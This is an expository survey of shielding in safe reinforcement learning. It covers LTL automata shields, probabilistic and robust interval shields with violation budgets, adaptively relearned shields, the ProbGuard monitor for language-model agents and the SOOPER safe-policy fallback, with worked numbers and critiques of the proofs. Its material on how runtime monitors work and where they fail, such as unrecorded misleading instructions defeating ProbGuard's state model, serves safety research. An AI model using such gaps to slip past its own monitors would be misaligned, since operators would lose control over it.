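SafeOpt and related methods assess the safety of one trial at a time, but in many tasks an action can lead to danger several steps later. A car that reaches the edge of a cliff at full speed has no safe action left, so the driver must brake well before the edge. A shield handles such cases by using a model of the environment to predict the consequences of actions and, at every step, restricting the agent to those that are safe enough in the long run. The agent can learn by any method within those limits.

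### From a written rule to a filter on actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. The idea came from formal verification, the field that proves programs correct. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and others had proposed attaching a shield to a finished system to correct the system's outputs as it runs.

The designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". A rule can be simple, such as "the reactor vessel never overheats", or involve timing, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Shields handle only safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank eventually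 fills" is not a safety rule, because however long the tank has gone unfilled, it may still fill later.

Software then translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and updates its state after each. With one reading per second, the automaton for the valve rule has five states: closed, open for one second, open for two, open for three or more, and violated. If the valve closes after only one or two seconds, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there. Pairing each state of the environment with a state of the automaton gives a combined model that contains all the information the rule depends on. In that model, every safety rule becomes the same requirement, never to enter a pair marked "violated".

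Alshiekh and colleagues treat the combined model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. Working backwards, the software marks every state from which the environment can force a violation, whatever the agent does. The shield permits all actions except those that could lead to a marked state. It can give the agent the permitted actions before each choice, or let the agent choose and then replace an unsafe action. The model can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real environment might do.

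### Shields that permit some risk

This filter forbids any action with even a tiny chance of a later violation, which in a random environment may be almost every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the game with an MDP. For each action a, their method computes v(a), the lowest probability of an eventual violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. The shield permits a if

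$$\theta \cdot v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a'),$$

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as dangerous as the safest one. In tests on the game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots, shielded agents committed fewer violations and learned from far fewer episodes.

This shield does not limit the violation rate over a whole episode because it is memoryless, meaning that its decisions depend only on the current state and not on the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a memoryless shield permits any action after which the agent could still keep the chance of a later violation at or below 10%. The agent walks down a corridor with 20 shortcuts, each with a 5% chance of a crash and a safe detour beside it. The shield permits every shortcut because the agent could take detours from then on. An agent that takes every shortcut will crash in 64% of episodes.

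In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) designed a shield that keeps track of a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed. They proved that this shield keeps every policy within the safety limit during and after training. Their proof assumes that the designer knows every safety-relevant transition probability exactly, which is rare in practice.

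### Intervals from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with intervals estimated from samples. For each state s and action a, the method draws N next states from a simulator, counts how often each one occurs, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. If a next state occurred K times, the upper end of the interval is the transition probability at which K or fewer occurrences would have a chance of τ/2, and the lower end is the one at which K or more would. The interval misses the true value with probability at most τ.

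The shield needs all the intervals to be correct. If there are ψ transitions and the whole method may fail with probability at most δ, each interval is allowed an error probability of τ = δ/ψ. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most the sum of the separate chances, which is δ.

For a transition that never occurred in N samples, the upper end has a simple formula:

$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N}.$$

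With 1,000 transitions and δ = 5%, τ is 0.00005. If none of 100 samples led to overheating, the upper limit on its probability is 10.1%. With 1,000 samples it is 1.05%, and with 20,000 it is 0.05%. The limit rises slowly with the number of transitions covered. For a single transition, the limit after 100 samples would be 3.6%, so covering a thousand times as many transitions makes it less than three times as high. For a million transitions, also after 100 samples, it would be 16%.

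Sampling cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions of the method. In one, the designer knows which transitions exist but not how likely they are. In the other, the designer knows only a minimum probability that every existing transition has. If all 1,000 samples of an action lead to the same next state, the lower limit on that transition's probability is 98.95%, which is too high for an unseen transition to have a probability of 2% or more.

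### The worst case over all intervals

An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets is a robust MDP. Let w(s) be the chance of a violation from state s when the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities take the worst values that the intervals permit. It is 1 in a violated state, and elsewhere

$$w(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,w(s'),$$

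where 𝒫(s,a) contains every distribution over next states that fits the intervals. The inner maximum is easy to find. The software shifts as much probability as the intervals permit toward the most dangerous next states, while keeping the total at 1. Robust value iteration applies the equation again and again until the values settle. Stopping early could leave them too low, so the shield uses values that are provably no lower than the exact solution.

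Small uncertainties add up over an episode. Suppose the designer cannot rule out that a reactor setting leads straight to overheating, though it never did in 1,000 samples. The worst-case chance of overheating is 1.05% per step, but 41% for an agent that has to run this setting for 50 steps. With 20,000 samples and no overheating, the 50-step chance falls to 2.6%. If w at the initial state exceeds the risk tolerance α, the method cannot build a shield, and the designer must collect more samples or accept more risk.

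### Spending the violation budget

An episode starts with a budget y = α. At each step, the agent proposes a probability ρ(a) for each action, together with a budget v_a(s′) for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

$$\sum_a \rho(a) \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v_a(s') \;\le\; y \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_a(s') \ge w(s').$$

The first condition prevents the average budget from growing, even in the worst case. The second ensures that the agent has enough budget for the safest option in whichever state it reaches. The budget for that state becomes the new y.

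Suppose the reactor's agent has a budget of 0.10 and can either hold the temperature or boost it. Holding carries no risk, but boosting leads to a warning state with a probability of at most 20%, and from there even the safest course has a worst-case violation chance of 80%. The worst-case risk of boosting is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which exceeds the budget, so the agent can't boost with certainty. It may instead boost with probability 0.10/0.16 = 62.5% and hold otherwise. That uses up the whole budget, so if the plant stays normal, the agent can then take only riskless actions.

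If the agent boosts with probability 50% instead, it uses 0.08 and has 0.02 left. In the experiments, the shield adds the same leftover amount to every next state, which here gives budgets of 0.02 in the normal state and 0.82 in the warning state. The warning state's budget is high because a violation is already likely from there. In the corridor with the 20 shortcuts, a budget of 0.10 allows two shortcuts and about a 5.5% chance of taking a third.

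The bound holds because the average budget starts at α and never rises. In a violated state w is 1, so the budget there must also be 1. The agent therefore reaches such a state with probability at most α.

### What the theorems guarantee

For the unknown environment M, the soundness theorem states that

$$\Pr\big(\text{every policy } \pi \text{ that the shield permits has } P_{M,\pi}(\text{violation}) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

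where the outer probability is over the samples. The inner probability is per episode and includes violations at any step. Because the statement covers all permitted policies at once, the agent can choose among them using whatever data it likes, which avoids the selection problem that undermines likelihood ratios. On the other hand, if an interval misses the true value, more episodes don't help, since the same faulty shield guards all of them.

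A second theorem limits the loss of reward. For every safe policy π in the true environment, the shield permits some policy π′ whose expected return J satisfies

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) - \frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \min_T \left[\varepsilon_0 + \gamma^T + \frac{TD + \Delta}{\kappa + TD + \Delta}\right].$$

Here Z is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. D is the largest gap between the true transition probabilities and any that fit the intervals, and Δ is the resulting error in w. The slack κ is how far below α the agent could keep the worst-case risk, and ε₀ is zero if the software solves for w exactly. T is the number of steps for which the policy used in the proof follows the good policy before switching to a very safe one. More samples shrink D and Δ, so ε tends to zero.

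At realistic sample sizes, the second theorem gives little information. With γ = 0.99, κ = 5%, D = 1% and the other errors at zero, ε is about 0.99. The returns of any two policies differ by at most 2Z/(1 − γ), so the bound excludes almost nothing. With D at 0.01%, ε is still 0.41.

### Memory and declared budgets

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) studied shields that see only the history of the episode and the agent's proposed action. They proved that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no such shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe policy.

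Their example has five states. A fair coin sends the agent to state A or state B, and each offers one harmless action and one that leads to certain disaster. The probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of these states is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent proposes the disastrous action in A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in B. Blocking the action would interfere with a safe policy that takes it only in A, and permitting it in both states would break the limit.

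The budget shield avoids this problem because the agent has to set a budget for each outcome before the coin lands. If it assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, the average is 0.5 and the shield accepts. The shield then permits the disastrous action in A but blocks it in B. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could therefore prove that their shield is near-optimal without contradicting the impossibility theorem.

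Without declared budgets, a shield needs an assumption about the branches the agent did not reach. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour there, so it permits every safe policy but also some unsafe ones. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour and enforces the limit, but in their tests it permitted only what the original all-or-nothing shield did. They got better results by starting from the all-or-nothing shield and adding permissions one at a time from a log of past proposals, keeping each only if the worst permitted policy stayed within the limit. The shield can also collect this log as it runs, provided that it updates only between episodes, because an update during an episode can let an unsafe policy through.

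The table shows two of their tests, both with a limit of 20% and an agent that ignores safety. In the first, a drone makes deliveries among obstacles. In the second, a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. Each cell gives the violation rate, followed by the share of the agent's proposals that the shield permitted.

| Shield | Drone | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% / all | 47.9% / all |
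| All-or-nothing | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 77.1% |
| Fixed risk threshold at each step | 24.0% / all | 47.9% / all |
| Built from a log, with memory | 20.0% / 65.6% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Built from a log, memoryless | 5.4% / 23.9% | 15.5% / 92.4% |

The fixed threshold had no effect in either test, for the same reason as in the corridor. The memoryless shield that Heck and colleagues built from the log does obey the limit, because they checked the total risk after each addition. It permitted far less than the shield with memory on the drone task, but slightly more on the battery task, because a permission that ignores history applies to every path leading to the same state, and the shield needs fewer log entries to become useful. All these shields assume that the model is known exactly.

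### Experiments with the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield on six tasks. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set δ to 5%.

| Task | Safety rule | Risk tolerance α |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
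| Gridworld | Never enter a cell with a bomb | 50% |
| Gridworld, timed rule | After a bomb, reach a medic cell within 10 steps and stay for the next step | 1% |
| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 5% |
| Pac-Man, slippery | The same, but one move in ten goes wrong | 50% |

The shield's model can leave out whatever has no effect on safety. The Pac-Man map has 28 free cells, so there are up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of the player and the ghost. The shield's model omits the coins and has 4,624 states.

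The researchers compared both versions of the robust shield with two baselines that used the 2025 shield, one with the true transition probabilities and the other with point estimates, which are the observed frequencies with no allowance for error. Both robust versions met the required safety level in every task with enough samples to build them. In slippery Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals too wide to build a shield. With few samples, the robust shields were cautious and earned less reward, but with more data they came close to the shield that used the true model.

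The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes, because small samples can miss possible outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 10%, for example, has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and its estimated probability is then zero.

At strict limits, the case for the robust shields rests on the theorem, because the experiments are weaker evidence. Each safety figure came from 15 episodes, with three random seeds. That is enough to notice a serious breach of the 50% limit used in four of the six tasks, but not to confirm that a shield meets a strict limit. A Pac-Man agent that meets the ghost in 10% of episodes, twice the limit, has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. Even 45 clean episodes across all three seeds would only rule out violation rates above 6.4% at 95% confidence.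 Confirming a 1% limit would take 299 clean episodes, as in the reactor setting, which has the same limit. The published curves average many such tests over the course of training, but the policy changes between tests. Three seeds are also too few to show whether the intervals hold 95% of the time.

### Where the samples come from

The theorem doesn't cover safety while the samples are being collected. The gridworld has 225 cells and five actions, so 20,000 samples per cell-action pair amount to 22.5 million steps, all taken before the shield exists and many of them next to bombs. In a simulator this is harmless, but in a real reactor it would mean trying every dangerous setting thousands of times. The intervals also account only for the error due to finite sampling, so if the simulator differs from the plant, the shield may be wrong however many samples it uses. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification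 Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the reliance on a fixed model, assumed to be correct, a key limitation of existing shields. Its own method monitors the assumptions at run time and builds a new shield when one is broken.

Records of past operation can replace the simulator. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) computed intervals from a fixed data set that an existing policy had produced. They assumed that the designer knows which transitions exist. On four benchmarks, their shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. But a cautious policy takes few risky actions, so the intervals for those actions stay wide and the shield is likely to block them.

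Galesloot and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the Clopper–Pearson method but much looser for rare events. With the same 1,000 transitions and δ = 5%, it gives a margin of 23 percentage points after 100 samples and 7.3 after 1,000, compared with Clopper–Pearson limits of 10.1% and 1.05% for an outcome that never occurred. Their shield guarantees that an acceptably safe continuation exists from each state. To keep the computation manageable, it ignores the risks an agent has already taken, as the shield in the corridor does.

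Other researchers did without a model of the transitions. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, kept the budget but let a neural network, the critic, estimate the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. When a proposal would exceed the budget, their algorithm ProSh mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. Here the budget limits expected discounted cost, not the probability of a violation. If the critic's error is at most e for every state and action, a policy with a sufficient starting budget x has an expected cost of at most

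$$x + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which was the entire cost limit in four of the six test tasks. Nobody can measure e without knowing the true costs, so the operator can't get a usable number from the formula early in training. The proof that ProSh loses almost no reward applies only to environments without randomness.

In simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, ProSh stayed below the limit throughout training on the two running tasks and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. It had occasional small violations on the two tasks that required steering around hazards to a goal, where the only algorithm that stayed safe earned almost no reward.

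Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, applied a critic to longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. The critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete a manoeuvre safely, and the shield makes manoeuvres with low estimates less likely but does not forbid them. On the larger of two city maps, a critic trained in advance reduced violations to nearly zero, and one that learned alongside the agent cut them by 87% compared with an unshielded agent using the same manoeuvres. The method has no proven limit on how often violations occur. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns an explicit model while the agent explores.

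## A shield that is relearned while the agent explores

An operator who has neither a simulator nor a log of past operation can't estimate transition probabilities before training starts. All the data must come from the agent's own actions, including the dangerous ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this case. The operator knows the graph of the MDP, which lists the states that can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. The agent explores behind a shield, and software uses its experience to learn a model and periodically computes a new shield from that model.

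*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) had already described this kind of loop for environments the operator knows less about. In that method, the software also had to infer the model's states from the agent's traces. The newer method is given the states and the graph, and estimates only the probabilities.

### Act, count, re-estimate

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of every action in every state. After each step, the agent updates the table and adds one to its count for the transition it just made. Every 1,000 episodes, the software turns the counts into a new model and computes a new shield.

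Let p(s,a) be the highest probability of staying safe for the next h steps that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. The shield normally permits the actions

$$\{\,a : p(s,a) \ge 1 - \theta\,\},$$

with θ = 5% and a lookahead of h = 100 steps in the standard setup. In some states no action meets this threshold. A fallback rule then permits every action whose p is within one percentage point of the best available. If the safest action has an 80% chance of staying safe, the shield permits everything from 79% upwards, so the 5% threshold limits risk only where a sufficiently safe action exists.

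When the model contains intervals instead of exact probabilities, p has a range of possible values. A pessimistic shield uses the lowest value the intervals allow, as the robust shield does. An optimistic shield uses the highest, so it treats an action as safe until the data indicate otherwise.

### Three ways to turn counts into a model

The researchers compared three estimators. The first gives a single probability for each transition. It counts every possible next state as if the agent had already seen it a few times (nine in the experiments). If an action has two possible results and one of them is a crash, the estimated crash probability starts at 50% and is still 9/118, or 7.6%, after 100 trials without a crash.

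Only the second estimator has a finite-sample guarantee. It computes intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, as Galesloot and colleagues did for a fixed data set.

The third, called linearly updating intervals (LUI), comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). It starts from a prior interval and a strength n, which is the number of observations the prior counts for. If a transition occurs k times in N trials, each end p of the interval moves to

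$$\frac{n\,p + k}{n + N}.$$

Suppose the prior interval runs from just above 0 to 1 and n is 10. If the agent never crashes, the upper limit on the crash probability is 10/110, or 9.1%, after 100 trials and 1% after 1,000. In a model with 1,000 transitions and δ = 10%, Hoeffding's margins after the same numbers of trials would be 22 and 7 percentage points. The experiments used LUI by default, with a strength between 5 and 10 depending on whether the data contradict the prior.

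The narrower intervals come without a guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) points out that a model learned with LUI need not contain the true one, although the intervals held up in tests. If two outcomes are equally likely, the LUI interval after 1,000 trials is one percentage point wide, but the observed frequency typically misses 50% by 1.6 points, so the interval contains the true value only about 27% of the time. LUI is much more reliable for rare dangers. If the true crash probability is 1%, the upper limit is too low only when all 1,000 trials pass without a crash, which almost never happens. With unlimited data, all three estimators converge to the true probabilities.

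### Why a cautious shield blocks its own data

A pessimistic model assigns a high worst-case risk both to actions that often end in a crash and to actions the agent has hardly tried, so the shield blocks both. The agent then collects no more data on the rarely tried action, its interval stays wide, and the shield keeps blocking it even if it is safe.

The researchers let the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, with 5% probability, it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids. When they limited these random picks to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. The restriction kept it from discovering better routes in two of the five test environments and made little difference to the reward in the other three.

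Exploring outside the shield removes any limit on violations during training. Suppose a robot walks 100 steps along a cliff, and at every step one of its four actions leads over the edge. If it ignores the shield and picks a random action on 5% of steps, its chance of falling from a random pick is 5% × ¼ = 1.25% per step, so about 72% of the walks end in a fall even with a perfect shield.

The first shield also offers little protection. There are no data before the first update, so nearly every action looks unsafe in the pessimistic model and the shield mostly uses its fallback rule. That rule permits every action when all of them look equally bad.

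Even without the random picks, Hoeffding intervals would not give a guarantee for the whole run. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of samples fixed in advance, but here the number of visits to a state depends on what happened earlier. The software also computes a new model at every update, and a run of 10,000 episodes involves nine models built from data. If each may be wrong with a probability of 10%, these probabilities add up to 90%. The threshold rule also ignores the risks the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can guarantee safety throughout learning because they collect all their samples before the agent starts and then track a violation budget.

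Another approach is to begin with rules that experts have proved safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a programming framework in which experts specify a shield in advance, including how it may loosen as the agent learns more. The agent can then gain freedom without leaving the safe region, but someone has to understand the system well enough to write the specification.

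### Results in five environments

The researchers ran 21 configurations 100 times each. They computed the violation rate of each final policy from the true model instead of estimating it from test episodes, so these rates have no sampling error from testing. The table gives the average share of unsafe episodes under the final policy for pessimistic LUI shields with different intervals between updates.

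| Environment | Danger | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another plane changes altitude at random | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Antlion | An ant may slip toward a predator | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | Slips in random directions near holes | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | One of two roads is risky but pays more | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity | Checkpoints lie close to a gravity well | 0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

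In most environments, the agent committed about as many violations during training with the adaptive shield as with a shield computed from the true model. The first update often caused a temporary drop in reward because it suddenly changed which actions the agent was permitted to take.

No update interval was best for every task. In the gravity task, updates every 250 episodes produced policies with no violations, but their average reward was −2.3, compared with 12.9 for updates every 2,000 episodes. An agent can avoid the gravity well by exiting early, but it then collects few checkpoints. In the aircraft task, frequent updates produced the least safe policies.

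The unshielded agents confirm that penalties are a weak safeguard. They received a strong penalty for every violation, yet in the gravity task 99.2% of their final episodes were unsafe. The checkpoint rewards were frequent enough to outweigh the penalty, and their average reward was 30.4. With a shield from the true model, 4.5% of episodes were unsafe and the reward was 19.9.

### How far ahead the shield looks

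Crossroads tests whether a shield can detect a danger that comes late. The agent chooses a road at the start, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield permitted the risky road, the agent took it for the higher reward, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, 0% were unsafe. Most of the danger probably lies near the end of the road, because if it were the same at every step, a 75-step lookahead would have shown a risk of about 32%, far above the threshold.

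The change in the gravity task was more gradual:

| Lookahead in steps | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

A 5% threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many episodes will be unsafe unless the lookahead covers the whole task. With the same threshold and a lookahead of 25 steps, more than a fifth of episodes were unsafe.

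### When pessimism makes the policy less safe

In the aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe under a 5% threshold. Lookahead does not explain this, because episodes last only 20 steps and the standard lookahead covers them completely. Part of the gap may come from the threshold rule, which Heck and colleagues showed does not limit the risk of a whole episode. But in this task the shield mostly used its fallback rule, which has no fixed limit. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, and until the shield has learned them, few actions look safe enough to meet the threshold.

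The fallback rule combined with pessimism can also keep the agent on a bad route. Suppose the agent has flown route A 1,000 times with 80 collisions and route B 20 times with none. With the same prior as before, LUI gives a risk interval of 7.9% to 8.9% for A and almost 0 to 33% for B. A pessimistic shield uses the upper bounds, which both exceed the 5% threshold, so the fallback rule permits only A, which has the lower upper bound. If B's true risk is 3%, the shield is forcing the agent onto the more dangerous route. An optimistic shield would permit B and block A, because only B's lower bound is below the threshold.

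The researchers observed this pattern in the aircraft task. The agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, which narrowed the route's interval and made it look safer than the alternatives. Later shields held the agent to that route, while optimistic shields let it look for a better one. This may also be why frequent updates did worse there, since they give the agent less time to explore before the shield restricts its choices. The researchers suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening the threshold as data accumulate. That would shift more violations into early training, which is acceptable only if the operator can survive them.

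### Predicting unsafe states in language-model agents

Transition counts can also help supervise agents built on large language models, such as a household robot that uses one to plan its next steps. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses records of an agent's runs to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, so that the system can intervene before it does. A later version is called ProbGuard.

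The model is a Markov chain, which has no actions because its transition probabilities already include the agent's usual choices. It therefore estimates what will happen if the agent carries on as usual, whereas a shield computes how safe the agent could still be if it acted as carefully as possible from now on. Wang and colleagues collect the runs before deployment and do not update the chain afterwards, so it becomes outdated if the agent's behaviour changes.

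Each state records a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. In one example, the facts are whether a metal fork is inside the microwave and whether the microwave is on. The software counts the transitions between these states and adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that those missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. It then computes the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state, in which both facts are true. In the example, this probability is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave, when there is still time to intervene before anyone switches it on.

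ProbGuard intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent reconsider. Wang and colleagues tested both options on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
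| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also cut the number of completed tasks by more than four fifths. Warnings were a better compromise. With them, the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. The original abstract reports this as "80.4% task completion", which is a percentage of what the agent achieved without monitoring.

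Wang and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated self-driving car, which does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe drive. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but it warned only a third of a second before one collision and a hundredth of a second before one traffic violation.

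The theorem behind ProbGuard concerns the accuracy of the prediction. If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ is the chain's estimate, then with enough runs

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The number of runs needed depends on how much the chain magnifies small estimation errors. Suppose that at each step a car has a 99.8% chance of staying in its current state, a 0.1% chance of crashing and a 0.1% chance of arriving. Its chance of eventually crashing is 50%. If the crash probability per step is wrongly estimated as 0.15% and the arrival probability is correct, the predicted chance of eventually crashing rises to 60%. The error grows from 0.05 to 10 percentage points, a factor of 200. In the driving chains this factor was between 10 million and 100 million, so Wang and colleagues switched to a simpler estimator with a weaker guarantee.

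For ε = 10 percentage points and δ = 5%, the driving tests would have needed 185 to 1,016 runs even with the simpler estimator, and the household tests 530 to about 100,000. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the theorem doesn't cover their results, though the results are still evidence that the monitor can be useful. Even with enough runs, the true risk could be 15% when the predicted risk is 5%.

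Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, object that standard theory of this kind does not directly apply to language-model agents, because each step depends on everything earlier in the context. ProbGuard's proof avoids this by assuming that the next state depends only on the current one. Whether that holds depends on which facts are chosen to describe the state. If an agent behaves differently just after reading a misleading instruction, and no fact records the instruction, the chain averages over agents that have read it and agents that have not, and may be wrong about both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an inadequate choice of states.

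An accurate prediction also does not limit the violation rate once the system starts to intervene. The chain describes how the agent behaved without warnings, but an agent that receives a warning may correct its plan or ignore it. With warnings in place, about one in seven household runs was still unsafe.

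## Robots and continuous control: falling back on a known policy

A robot's position, speed and joint angles vary continuously, so it rarely visits the same state twice, and software can't count transitions as it does in a gridworld. But many robots come with a cautious controller that already works, such as one that engineers trained in a simulator, and this can serve as the safe reference policy. The agent tries a new policy, and the reference policy takes over before the new one does too much harm.

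Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built an algorithm called SOOPER on this idea. They call the safe reference policy a policy prior, because it contains what the engineers knew before learning began. The limit applies to the expected discounted cost of an episode,

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where c is the cost of a single step, γ is the discount factor and d is the cost budget. Every policy the robot runs while learning has to meet this limit.

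### How the switch works

The robot's next state is f(s,a) plus random noise, and the agent does not know f. After each episode, SOOPER fits a model to all the data so far. The model predicts the next state as μ_n(s,a), with an uncertainty σ_n(s,a) that is large where data are scarce.

When the new policy proposes an action a in state s, SOOPER forecasts the cost of taking that action and then letting the safe policy finish the episode:

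$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big], \qquad s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a.$$

The forecast comes from simulated episodes in the model, and the λ term makes it pessimistic wherever the model is uncertain. The robot takes the proposed action only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where C_t is the discounted cost of the episode so far. Otherwise the safe policy takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

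Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 5, with no discounting, and its new policy proposes actions that each cost 1.

| Step | Cost so far | Proposed action | Safe policy afterwards | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | New policy |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | New policy |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | New policy |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 | Safe policy |

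At step 4 the total would exceed the budget, so the safe policy takes over. This keeps the robot within budget because the test at step 3 set aside 1.8 for the safe policy, and 3.0 + 1.8 is 4.8. The new policy is gradually allowed to do more as data reduce the penalty for uncertainty. If that penalty made up 0.5 of the total at step 4, reducing it to 0.05 would lower the total for the same action to 4.95, which passes the test.

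The new policy trains only in simulation, where it has no cost constraint. A simulated episode ends wherever the switch would fire, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the safe policy would still earn from there. If a better route exists within the budget, the agent learns to take it and avoid the switch. The method's optimism comes from a bonus proportional to σ_n at each step, which leads the agent to places where new data would improve the model. Many earlier algorithms first explored only to gather data and pursued reward afterwards.

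### The safety theorem and a gap in its proof

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost is at most d in every episode of learning. It assumes Gaussian noise and known Lipschitz constants for f, the reward and the cost. It also assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of f, the same kind of bound that engineers could not supply for SafeOpt. The model must be calibrated, meaning that f lies within a known multiple of σ_n around μ_n for all states, actions and episodes at once. Finally, the safe policy must meet the budget in every environment consistent with the initial model, and its expected cost from any state must not exceed that of the best policy within the budget.

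The proof first shows that, if the model is calibrated, Q_n is never below the true expected cost of taking the action and then switching to the safe policy. Each action that passes the test therefore leaves enough of the budget for the safe policy. If the first action fails the test, the safe policy runs for the whole episode, which by assumption stays within the budget. If a later action fails, the safe policy uses the budget that the previous test ensured would remain. If every action passes, the accumulated cost stays below d throughout.

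This argument works when the environment has no randomness. With noise, the step about later actions has a gap, because it bounds the expected cost as if the time of the switch were fixed in advance, but the switch tends to happen after unlucky random outcomes.

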